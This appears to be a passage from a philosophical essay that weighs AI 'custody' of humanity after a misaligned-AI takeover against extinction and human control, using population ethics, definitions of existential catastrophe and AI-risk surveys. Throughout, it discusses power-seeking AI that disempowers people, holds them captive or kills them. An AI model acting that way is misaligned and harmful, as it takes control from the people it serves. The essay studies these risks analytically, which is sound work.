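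One solution is to count only the preferences that people had before the takeover. For most people, these would include a wish not to have their minds rewritten. But people's wants also change for ordinary reasons, and it would be odd to judge a contented 60-year-old gardener's life by the wish to be famous that she had at 20. A better rule might accept changes that people would endorse if they knew what had caused them. Gradual resignation is a hard case for this rule, because someone could understand that they had stopped wanting freedom because it was out of reach, and still be glad of the change.

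Soares expects a more drastic kind of change. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But an AI that preserved humans might also alter them deeply, as people who preserved the natural world might alter it to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste. The result could be a facsimile of humanity, which Soares doesn't count as sparing us. On a preference-based account, he is right, even if every facsimile is delighted with its life, because the wants of the people it replaced remain frustrated.

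### Wishes about distant strangers

Satisfying a person's wish about people a million years from now may not make that person's own life go better. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. The cure satisfies one of Parfit's desires, but it is hard to believe that it makes his life go better.

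A defender of preference-based value can respond by counting only wishes about one's own life, including the people and projects in it. This removes humanity's great future from the table and raises *s* from 0.75 to 0.83 for the parent, and from 0.09 to 0.85 for the enthusiast. The two disagreed about custody almost entirely because of the future of strangers. But the restriction is too strong for someone who has spent forty years working towards the settlement of Mars, because the distant future is part of their life's project.

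Counting every wish about the far future raises another problem, because the wishes conflict. Some people want humans to fill the galaxy, and others want them to leave it alone. No outcome could satisfy everyone, so the assumption that control fully satisfies all five preferences was too generous. If control met only three of the parent's ten points for the future, *s* would be 75/93, or 0.81. Later generations under control would also have their own ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares, who care about the long-term future, say that locking civilisation into the values of 21st-century humans would be "outright dystopian". People who agree want their descendants to be free to reject the other wishes that people hold today.

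### What people would want if they knew more

Some preferences depend on factual beliefs. One participant in the thread with Christiano said that, from a purely selfish perspective, they might prefer that a misaligned AI kill everyone, because they would rather bet on copies of themselves elsewhere in the multiverse than find out what the AI planned for humans. Going by actual preferences, this person ranks at least some kinds of custody below extinction. But if there are no such copies, the preference rests on a false belief and would not count in an account based on informed preferences.

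Soares's claim about reflection is harder to assess, because a parent who cares more about two children than about ten billion galaxies need not have any facts wrong. Some parents might care more about the universe after thinking about its size. Others might find that its size doesn't move them, or that they had only claimed to care about the far future. The result could also depend on who guided the reflection and which arguments they presented first. Soares's claim was a guess made in passing, but it could greatly affect *s*, which would fall from 0.75 to 0.09 if reflection did give the parent the enthusiast's weights.

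## People born under AI custody

In the illustrative custody scenario, about 12 million people are born after the takeover for every person alive when it happens. Whether their lives count in favour of custody depends on what we compare custody with, and on whether bringing someone into existence can benefit that person.

### How a takeover changes who exists

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, starts from the fact that each of us grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm cell. If your parents had conceived a child a month or more earlier or later than they conceived you, that child would have been somebody else. So anything that changes when people conceive, or with whom, changes who exists. Parfit asks how many people could truly say they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

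A takeover would change who is born much faster than railways did, because it would disrupt daily life everywhere at once. With 100 million births a year, about 75 million babies would already have been conceived, and they would exist under either custody or control. Nearly all of the other 10^17 people would exist only under custody.

Suppose a woman is born 200 years into custody and has a life at welfare 50. She would not have been better off if humans had kept control, because she would never have existed. This is an example of the non-identity problem, in which an outcome can seem worse for future people even though no particular person is worse off in it. In Parfit's best-known example, a 14-year-old girl has a child who gets a bad start in life but whose life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child with a better start. Most people who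 consider the case think it would have been better to wait, but they can't say that she made her child worse off.

*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) describes two women deciding whether to have a child. Any child Sarah has will live happily but die at 40. Clare will have such a child if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who lives to 80. Most people think that Sarah may have her child and that Clare ought to wait. Both women would treat their children the same way, so the objection to Clare conceiving now must come from the other child she could have had. Custody is like Sarah's choice when the alternative is extinction, and like Clare's when the alternative is human control.

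### Custody compared with control

A narrow person-affecting view counts an outcome as worse only if it is worse for particular people. With ordinary lifespans, the 8 billion people alive at the takeover each have half a life left, worth 25 under custody and 45 under human control, so together they lose 1.6 × 10^11. People conceived after the takeover add nothing to this loss as long as their lives are worth living. On this view, the AI could keep them at welfare 1 instead of 50 without making custody worse.

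Parfit rejects narrow views because of cases like this. In his example, a community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. The later people owe their existence to the policy, so it isn't worse for any of them, but it still seems bad. He proposes that if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome in which people are worse off is the worse one. This principle ranks custody below a free humanity of the same size that stays on Earth at welfare 90. It doesn't apply to the illustrative control, which contains ten trillion times as many people.

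Parfit defends the No-Difference View, on which a lower quality of life is just as bad when it is worse for nobody as when it is worse for someone. Suppose there is money for only one of two medical programmes. One tests pregnant women and treats a condition that would disable the child. The other tests women who plan to conceive, and tells those with a temporary condition to wait two months. Each would prevent 1,000 disabilities a year, but only the pregnancy tests would help children who would have existed anyway. Parfit considers the programmes equally worthwhile. By the same reasoning, if people in custody have a quality of life of 50 when different people could have lived at 90, that is just as bad as if the same people could have lived at 90.

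The philosopher David Boonin disagrees. He accepts that such choices can make things go much worse, but holds that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. As Parfit explains, on this view a wealthy society may permissibly choose an energy policy that will kill tens of thousands of people in 500 years, if those people would not otherwise have existed. Similarly, if developers cause a takeover in which the AI keeps humans for 300 years and then kills all 8 billion of them, the developers' choice is worse for none of those victims. But the AI's later choice to kill them is worse for all of them, because by then they exist and could have gone on living.

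Narrow views also have trouble with series of choices. Suppose an AI is deciding which two people to raise and how long to let them live. The lifespans come from another of Parfit's examples.

| Option | Who lives, and to what age | Total years |
|---|---|---|
| D | Mary to 70, Kate to 50 | 120 |
| E | Kate to 60, Ruth to 25 | 85 |
| F | Ruth to 30, Jill to 10 | 40 |

Only Kate exists in both D and E, and she does better in E. Only Ruth exists in both E and F, and she does better in F. A narrow view therefore ranks E above D and F above E, although each step removes many years of good life.

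Many philosophers accept what narrow views imply about the non-identity problem. Thornley presents a harder case in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*. If the only options are to create Amy at welfare 1 or Bobby at welfare 100, narrow views permit either. The case then adds a third option, creating both at welfare 10. If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may leave her worse off than she could have been merely to avoid creating a second person with a good life. If creating both is permissible, we may make Bobby's life far worse in order to create someone with a mediocre life. And if we must create Bobby alone, then adding an impermissible option has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

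### Custody compared with extinction

Narrow views, such as presentism and necessitarianism, give no weight to the good lives of people conceived after the takeover, so on these views custody is better than extinction by only the 2 × 10^11 it gives people already alive.

On a wide person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another if it would be less good for the people in it than the other would be for the people in that one. This requires that being created can benefit someone, as McMahan also holds, even though never being born would have been bad for nobody. Parfit argues that if someone called Sam would suffer for fifty years, creating him would be bad for him, even though there would be no Sam to enjoy the relief if he were never created. If existence can harm Sam, Parfit argues, a happy existence can benefit someone else. In 1984 he had relied on impersonal principles to solve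 the non-identity problem, but he later called this a bad mistake because a person-affecting explanation was available.

A two-tier view gives some weight to the benefit of being created, but less than it gives to a benefit for someone who would exist anyway. The table shows how quickly that weight begins to matter.

| Weight of the benefit of being created | Share of custody's advantage over extinction that comes from descendants | *s* |
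|---|---|---|
| 0 (narrow view) | none | 0.56 |
| 4 × 10^-21 | almost none | 0.28 |
| 4 × 10^-8 | half | 10^-13 |
| 0.05 | nearly all | 5.6 × 10^-14 |
| 1 (wide view) | nearly all | 5.6 × 10^-14 |

At full weight, custody's advantage over extinction is 25 million times as large as on the narrow view. Yet *s* falls to the total view's figure, because the wide view also counts the 10^30 people who would be born under control. Someone who adopts a wide view to include descendants among the reasons for custody therefore has a much stronger reason to prevent the takeover.

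Even if new lives have a low weight, creating enough of them can make up for killing existing people. At a weight of 0.05, a new life at welfare 50 counts for 2.5, so ten such lives make up for killing one person who would have gained 25. An AI that killed everyone and raised a new population would make up for the killings in about 800 years. Roberts rejects two-tier views for this kind of reason. She doubts that creating any number of happy children, whether twenty or more, could make up for ruining the life of one who already exists.

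Parfit's final version of the wide view counts both how much an outcome benefits people in total and how much it benefits each of them. He thinks a million people at welfare 1,000 would be better than a hundred billion at welfare 1, although the second group has a hundred times the total welfare. On this view, an AI that fills space with barely tolerable human lives does not necessarily produce a better outcome than one that keeps fewer people at a much higher level of welfare. But the view does not narrow the gap in value between custody and human control, because control has both more people and better lives.

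Other philosophers use "wide" differently. In Thornley's sense, a wide view requires us to create the better off of two possible people if we create one of them, but doesn't require us to create happy people. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, builds a view of this kind by matching people in one outcome with counterparts in another. On such views, it counts against custody if descendants would be worse off under it than under control, but their happy lives don't count in favour of custody over extinction.

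*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) describes a rule that first adds up the gains and losses of people who exist in both outcomes. For people who exist in only one, it compares equal numbers from each outcome, assigning each person the average welfare of their group. Any people left over in the larger group count only if their lives are bad.

| Change | Gain to people alive at the takeover | Gain from descendants |
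|---|---|---|
| From extinction to custody | 2 × 10^11 | 0 |
| From custody to control | 1.6 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^18 |
| From extinction to control | 3.6 × 10^11 | 0 |

The gains from extinction to custody and from custody to control add up to about 4 × 10^18, but the gain from extinction directly to control is only 3.6 × 10^11. No set of values for the three outcomes could produce these differences, so *s* is undefined. Thomas offers the rule for choices between two options and suggests that methods from voting theory might extend it to three or more.

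### When some lives under custody are bad

The asymmetry is the view that we ought to avoid creating people with bad lives but have no duty to create people with good ones. The usual explanation is that a person with a bad life has a complaint, but if we don't create a happy person, nobody exists to complain.

If bad lives count against an outcome but good lives don't count in its favor, a tiny share of bad lives is enough to make custody worse than extinction. Twenty billion lives at welfare −10 would cancel the value of sparing the 8 billion. That is one in five million of the people born under custody, or about twenty a year. If one life in a million were this bad under both custody and control, custody would rank slightly below extinction, and control far below custody.

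Thomas is not persuaded that a few bad lives should make us favour extinction. He borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. Good lives may justify creating a population that includes some bad ones, even if they never require it. Pummer similarly holds that future suffering gives us a reason that can require us to act, while future happiness gives us only a permitting reason. With this distinction, a few miserable people no longer count decisively against custody when most lives are good. Thomas notes that a great many views would still support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives. For custody, these would include work on how a misaligned AI would treat the people it kept.

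McMahan uses a similar problem to attack the asymmetry. He imagines that we could populate a distant planet where most people would have good lives but a minority would certainly have bad ones. If only the bad lives count, we must leave the planet empty, which he finds implausible. Roberts answers that each possible inhabitant has a high chance of a good life, so settling the planet is permissible for the same reason that a parent may take a favourable gamble for a child. But she still ranks the settled planet, where some lives are bad, below the empty one.

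Her rule for ranking outcomes would likewise put custody with some miserable descendants below custody without births, if nobody already alive minded being childless. It doesn't put custody below extinction, because it applies only when the outcome with fewer people is worse for nobody who exists in it, and extinction by takeover is worse for 8 billion people.

### Broome's objection to neutrality

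In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) shares Narveson's feeling that creating happy people is neutral, and calls this the intuition of neutrality. But he argues that it cannot be right about how good outcomes are.

If creating a person and creating nobody were equally good, creating a woman at welfare 40 would be exactly as good as creating her at 50, although 50 is better for her. Defenders of neutrality must therefore treat creating her and creating nobody as incommensurable, as critical-range views do.

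Broome then shows that this kind of neutrality can cancel real losses. Consider a man in custody and a woman whom the AI might create:

- In A, he lives to 80 and she never exists.
- In B, he lives to 80 and she lives to 40.
- In C, he lives to 60 and she lives to 70.

C seems better than B, because she gains more than he loses and the years are shared more equally. B is not worse than A, since adding her is neutral. So C is not worse than A. But between A and C, the man loses twenty years of life and the only other change is her supposedly neutral addition, so C should be worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows the loss.

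If differences in population size are neutral, larger differences can prevent larger losses from making an outcome worse. Broome's example is climate change, which will kill huge numbers of people but will also change how many people ever live. If the change in population size is neutral, climate change as a whole may be neutral too, which he considers absurd. Likewise, on a critical-range view, the births that extinction prevents can stop it from counting as worse than custody, even though it kills 8 billion people.

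Broome concludes that at most one level of welfare can be neutral. The value of added lives will then often outweigh everything else, as it does on the total view. He considers discounting later welfare to avoid this, but rejects the idea because a discount rate high enough to help would make the thousands of killings in Caesar's Gallic Wars far worse than the millions in the Second World War.

Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, notes that many people who find neutrality attractive also think human extinction would be very bad, even though extinction is just an extreme fall in population. He suggests that neutrality may still hold as a claim about duty. A couple might do nothing wrong by staying childless, even if their child would have made the world better. Developers might likewise have no duty to the people who could be born under custody, even if those lives would make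 the outcome better. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) argues that the original intuition, correctly interpreted, withstands his criticisms.

### Losses to people who never exist

McMahan tries to explain why extinction would be so bad in terms of the people who would never live, not merely the welfare they would add to a total. As Roberts reconstructs it, his argument begins with the philosopher Jonathan Glover's imagined pill, which makes everyone's life better but leaves them all infertile. If taking the pill makes the outcome worse, the explanation must involve the people who would have been born. McMahan concludes that possible people matter for their own sakes, whether or not they ever exist, and that a good life benefits the person who has it.

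But even if all three claims are true, a person can matter morally without all of that person's losses mattering. Under Roberts's "loss distinction thesis," a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. So a miserable child's suffering counts against the outcome in which the child is born, but the happiness a child would have had doesn't count against an outcome in which that child is never born. Parfit argues that if existence can harm, it can also benefit. Roberts can agree that it does both and still deny that missing the benefit makes an outcome worse.

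On Roberts's view, extinction by takeover is worse than good custody because of what the 8 billion victims lose, and the 10^17 people who would never be born do not make it any worse. Anyone who thinks Glover's pill would be a catastrophe will find this unsatisfying, but Roberts argues that McMahan has to show that her own thesis is false rather than assume it is.

McMahan acknowledges a dilemma for his own position. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to prevent extinction is also weaker than many believe. If it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. The dilemma seems less serious if such reasons add up, because a reason far too weak to oblige any couple to have a child could still be enormous when multiplied across 10^17 people.

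### Complaints against the AI

Parfit considers whether rights could solve the non-identity problem. When a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man wrote angrily to *The Times* that his own mother had been 14. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit thinks that even if the man had a right to a better start in life, he could waive it. People born under custody might also waive their right to freedom, though some would surely refuse.

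People born under AI custody also differ from the child of a young mother in another way. His mother could not have had him when she was older, but an AI could free its captives at any time. A woman born under custody cannot say that the developers made her worse off by losing control of the AI, because she would not exist if they had kept it. But if freedom would improve her life, the AI makes her worse off by continuing to hold her. The non-identity problem doesn't affect this second complaint, because she would be the same person after her release.

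Being created into dependence can also matter on Roberts's view. She treats adding happy people as neutral only under restrictions, the simplest being that no available outcome is better for them. In one of her examples, a man could live alone at a welfare level of 10, live at 12 with a second person created at 1 as a slave or organ donor, or live with that person at 5 each. The second person's life is worth living even at 1, but it counts against the outcome because that person could have had 5.

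Whether custody meets this restriction depends on who is choosing. Developers who cannot influence how an AI treats its captives may have no option that is better for the people born later, but the AI almost certainly has one. If it could raise them at a welfare level of 90 but raises them at 50, the restriction implies that the result is worse than allowing no births. Thornley cites a general objection to views of this kind: they give us a reason to prefer that someone never exist merely because their good life could have been better. The objection applies here if a captive at 50 would be glad to be alive.

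## The definition of existential catastrophe as lost potential

Custody can be almost as bad as extinction, as good as control, or anywhere in between, depending on the theory. Calling both custody and extinction "existential catastrophes" hides this range. The usual definitions refer to a loss of humanity's potential. Whether they are neutral between theories depends on what potential is, how much of it humanity must lose, and who counts as humanity.

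### From shrieks to unrecoverable dystopia

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such disasters into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, a form of life with powers far beyond today's. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses almost everything we value.

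A badly programmed superintelligence appears in two of these classes. It causes a bang if its goals lead it to annihilate humankind, as when someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculating device. It causes a shriek if it takes over and carries out faulty goals. Custody fits best as a shriek, although it would also count as a crunch if the AI kept its humans exactly as they are today.

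The 2002 paper also calls a disaster terminal if it kills its victims or cripples them so badly that they have little chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom's examples for an individual include a life sentence in prison. By this test, custody would be a catastrophe because of its effect on the people in it, but perhaps not if they wanted little beyond a home and a family.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept much the same definition but replaced the four classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Only in the last two does humanity reach technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. "Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life, and a civilisation of superintelligent machines can be technologically mature. On a strict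 reading, then, an AI that kills every human and builds such a civilisation has not caused human extinction in Bostrom's sense. That outcome and custody would both be flawed realisations if they achieved only a small part of the value otherwise possible and nobody could put them right.

Losses that may not be permanent are harder to classify. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. If people escape, the loss was not permanent, yet anyone worried about existential catastrophe would want to avoid such a regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Falling under the regime is one such event, and losing the last hope of escape is another.

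Custody is permanent by definition, but people living under an AI could rarely be certain that they would never be free. Suppose they had a 1% chance of regaining control, along with the resources the AI had taken. On the total view, *s* would then be 0.01 instead of 5.6 × 10^-14, and nearly all the value of custody would come from that chance. If the AI later killed its captives, it would cause a second existential catastrophe, mainly by eliminating that chance.

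In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He distinguishes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, which is "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Custody belongs in the last category. According to the EA Forum, Ord subdivides dystopias by whether none, some, or most of the actors living under them want them. Custody could fall into any of these groups, since the AI might want it when no human does, and people might come to like it.

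The illustrative custody counts as "terrible" only if the term is comparative. Lives there have a welfare of 50, compared with 20 in the past, and a historian who didn't know about the alternative might call it a golden age.

### Potential, threshold and subject

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers three meanings of "potential". One is the value of the best future still possible. By this measure, humanity loses no potential under a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling, because the best future is still possible. Even extinction might not rule that future out, since an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could reassemble everyone atom by atom.

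Potential could also mean the value we would expect if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this reading because it would miss many dictatorships that would be catastrophes precisely because people would not act well. It handles custody more easily, since the captives could not free themselves however well they acted. That leaves expected value, which brings Greaves back to a definition close to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's.

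Expected value requires probabilities, which makes it unclear when the catastrophe happens if a takeover is secret. In Greaves's example, a dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else hopes to overthrow it, and their estimate of the future's value falls sharply only when they discover the truth. Greaves prefers to date the catastrophe to the takeover, which makes the dictatorship permanent, rather than to the discovery. She therefore asks what an event would cause, not what it would reveal.

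How large a loss must be to count as "drastic" is a matter of choice. Greaves suggests 90% of the expected value of humanity's future, but considers 50% reasonable too. If control was almost certain before the takeover, custody removes a fraction 1 − *s* of that value.

| View | *s* | Loss under custody | Catastrophe at 50%? | Catastrophe at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.6 × 10^-14 | nearly 100% | yes | yes |
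| Average | 0.43 | 57% | yes | no |
| Variable-value, *K* = 10^12 | 0.54 | 46% | no | no |
| Presentism, 40 years in custody against 1,400 under control | 0.03 | 97% | yes | yes |
| The same, with years discounted at 3% | 0.56 | 44% | no | no |
| Presentism, equally long and good lives in both | 1 | none | no | no |

Whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on humanity's prospects beforehand. Suppose there was a 5% chance of control and a 95% chance of extinction. If extinction has a value of 0 and control a value of 1, the future had an expected value of 0.05. On the average view, custody would then raise expected value more than eightfold. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly raises expected value an existential eucatastrophe. Someone who held the average view could therefore call the same takeover a catastrophe if they had been optimistic about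 humanity's prospects and a eucatastrophe if they had been pessimistic. On the total view, it would be a catastrophe in both cases.

Any threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, turning extinction into custody counts for nothing if custody is an existential catastrophe, as though *s* were 0, and counts in full if it isn't, as though *s* were 1. On the average view, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% switches between these results. Bostrom offers maxipok only as an aid to setting priorities, but it is poorly suited to deciding how much to spend on making a misaligned AI spare people.

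The choice of whose potential counts matters most if the AI's own minds have welfare. If only the potential of *Homo sapiens* counts, nothing the AI builds for itself can make up for the loss. If the potential of all Earth-originating intelligent life counts, an AI civilisation worth a quarter as much as a future under human control preserves a quarter of the potential. Killing all 8 billion people would then lose three quarters of it, which is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one. Greaves accepts that replacing humanity need not be a catastrophe if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Even an AI without sentience might avoid a catastrophe by creating large numbers of happy beings of some other kind. Ord also uses "humanity" broadly, and *are existential risks just about humanity* reports that he does not mean to exclude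 the value of the environment or other animals.

The definition includes impersonal value because it measures loss against humanity's whole potential, not because of how large a loss it requires. Most of that potential consists of lives that will never begin if humans lose control. Adding up value across the whole possible future counts the absence of those lives as a loss, but a narrow person-affecting view does not. A definition could avoid this by counting only the potential of people already alive.

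### Whether the definition presupposes the total view

Bostrom considered a person-affecting definition in 2002. Many people now alive want very much not to die, so a desirable posthuman world might be one that includes as many of them as possible. If so, a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be an existential disaster unless life extension or freezing had kept today's people from dying first. Bostrom said this raised a profound problem about value, which he would not try to resolve, so his original definition left room for a person-affecting reading. On that reading, custody under an AI that soon cured ageing might not be an existential disaster.

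In 2013 Bostrom made assumptions much closer to the total view to measure how serious a risk is. He assumed that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. He described this as a simplified version of one important class of theories. His most conservative estimate of humanity's potential is a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or at least 10^16 lives. That estimate supports a strong case against extinction but not against custody, since the illustrative custody contains ten times that many lives. The case against custody depends on his much larger figures for settling space.

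Bostrom and Ord both offer reasons to prevent existential catastrophe that don't require the total view. Ord's five "moral foundations", listed in the EA Forum's *ethics of existential risk*, are the future, the present, the past, civilisational virtues and cosmic significance. These make a broad case against extinction, but on most of them custody is much better than extinction.

A duty to the past, for example, might require us to pass on what our ancestors left us. People in custody could still teach their languages and read old poems to their grandchildren, if the AI let them. Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics on a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. Custody could preserve some parts of that project, such as cultural traditions and the lives of grandchildren, but would damage others, such as the pursuit of a more just society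 and a potentially endless search for knowledge.

Civilisational virtues are traits such as patience and prudence in humanity as a whole. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is gaining power but is still immature. Building an AI recklessly shows the same vice whether the AI kills people or keeps them in custody, so by this standard humanity is equally at fault in both cases. But this standard judges only the decision to take the risk, so it doesn't measure how much people lose in each outcome.

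Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, defines a civilisation as a cohesive, highly coordinated structure that changes its environment in an organised way, for reasons that persist over long periods. This definition allows a stronger argument. If the AI did all the organising, people in custody might no longer form a civilisation, and so could have no civilisational virtues. Custody would then destroy those virtues as completely as extinction would, which would matter to anyone who valued them for their own sake.

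Cosmic significance, by contrast, is a reason to prefer custody to extinction. If there is no life elsewhere, humans may be the only beings able to appreciate the universe. Some of them could still do so in custody, but nobody could if an unconscious AI drove humans extinct.

Living people might also have enormous potential. Bostrom argues that after technological maturity, how much life a person can have will be proportional to the physical resources they control, because a mind running on a computer can use more computation to have more experience. He therefore thinks that someone with a person-affecting view should also judge a future by how much value it can produce over the remaining lifetime of the universe. His lower bound for software minds is 10^54 years of subjective life, which would be about 10^44 years for each of 8 billion people. Even if people in custody each lived 1,400 years,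 *s* would be about 10^-41.

On presentism, custody can therefore be as close to extinction in value as it is on the total view, even though presentism counts no future people. But this holds only if the ten-trillionth year of a life matters as much as the tenth, and if free people would share the universe among themselves instead of having descendants. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the same custody would have an *s* of 0.98.

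The definition is worded neutrally, but applying it to custody requires a value judgement. Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would help, because people with different values will disagree either about which events are existential catastrophes or about how bad those events are. Bostrom's 2013 definition combines descriptive and evaluative criteria. Premature extinction counts even if it is relatively benign, whereas a flawed realisation counts only if most of the possible value is lost. His 2002 position was that extinction would not count if it were really better not to exist.

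For simplicity, Greaves assumes that premature extinction is enormously bad, and defines an existential catastrophe as any event that is about as bad or worse. She acknowledges that this benchmark will not suit everyone. Someone who sees little harm in extinction may still think that a permanent totalitarian regime would be a catastrophe, and would need a different standard to explain why.

### Carlsmith's sixth premise

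Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) separates the loss of power from the judgement that it is a catastrophe. Its argument covers the years to 2070 and has six premises, each given a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build powerful AI agents that plan strategically | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
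| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The first five premises multiply to 5.4%, and the sixth lowers the result only to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Disempowerment includes both extinction and custody. Carlsmith assigns the sixth premise 95%, which leaves only a 5% chance that a permanent loss of power would be tolerable.

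On a presentist view, the sixth premise could have a very different probability. Suppose that one takeover in four ends in extinction, as Redwood Research guesses, and that the other three spare everyone. If custody is not a drastic loss to the people alive at the time, the premise has a probability of 25% and the overall probability is 1.4%. If custody deprives each of them of more than a thousand years of life, and all years count equally, the premise has a probability of 100% and the overall probability is 5.4%. A presentist who thought the two possibilities equally likely would put the premise at about 63% and the overall probability at 3.4%.

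These probabilities still depend on classifying custody as either a catastrophe or not. With years discounted at 3%, 40 years of custody loses 44% of the value of control, just under the 50% threshold for a catastrophe. Weighting each outcome by the size of the loss would give the sixth premise a value of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.44, or 0.58, instead of 0.25.

### The trouble with the word "existential"

"Existential" sounds like it refers to a threat to existence, so people who hear of an existential risk from AI may think only of death. Some of Bostrom's other terms invite the same mistake. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* observes that "terminal", in his sense, does not mean the end of our lineage, since that would contradict the part of his definition that includes disasters people survive. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about "existential" and thinks a different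 term would ideally cover the broader idea, but she keeps the word for consistency with existing discussions. She adds that it could refer to the existence of a flourishing future.

There is a good case for a term that covers more than extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last people die. If we could speak only of extinction, we would have to blame the volcano, although humanity lost most of its prospects when the regime took over. An AI that keeps humans for 300 years before killing them presents the same problem.

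Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what the speaker means, because everyone understands it. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives the same advice. This would help listeners who care mainly about whether people now alive survive, since they can't tell from a warning about "existential risk" alone how much of the danger is death.

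## Which losses AI risk estimates count

One forecaster's published probability of AI catastrophe can be several times another's, even if they expect exactly the same things from AI, because one counts every takeover and the other counts only takeovers that kill everyone. People often call such a figure P(doom), short for "probability of doom". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), doom can include extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating its probability.

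### Questions that merge extinction with disempowerment

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

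The question leaves a value judgement to the respondent. If "severe" describes the loss of power, all custody counts, however pleasant. If it describes harm, custody counts only for respondents who think it about as bad as extinction. Suppose that AI would cause extinction only through a takeover, and that one takeover in four would cause extinction, as Redwood Research guesses. If a respondent who counts all custody answers 5%, that means a 5% chance of takeover and a 1.25% chance of extinction. If a respondent who leaves custody out gives the same answer, it means a 5% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of takeover.

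Journalists mostly ignored the second half of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines as all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In November 2026, researchers put the same question, word for word, to language models, which gave about 10%. They published the result as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). So publications have described the same event both as extinction and as existential risk.

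AI Impacts also gave other versions of the question to different respondents. When asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The higher median is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome, and it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Limiting the original question to the next 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean to 14.4%. For a separate question about "extremely bad" long-run results, with human extinction as the example, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 9%.

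AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods takes the similar answers to the four questions as a sign that the finding is robust. The answers are good evidence that the typical respondent gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or something like it. But none of the four questions is about extinction alone, so the answers cannot show how much of that 5% is the chance of extinction itself.

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part and doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. Grace replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern and that at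 least one survey should ask.

When researchers can name their own worries, they tend to name something other than extinction. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey with thousands of open-ended answers, which the team sorted by hand. The person who did most of the sorting found the concerns more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests. This is consistent with the 5% figure, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something they consider almost certain.

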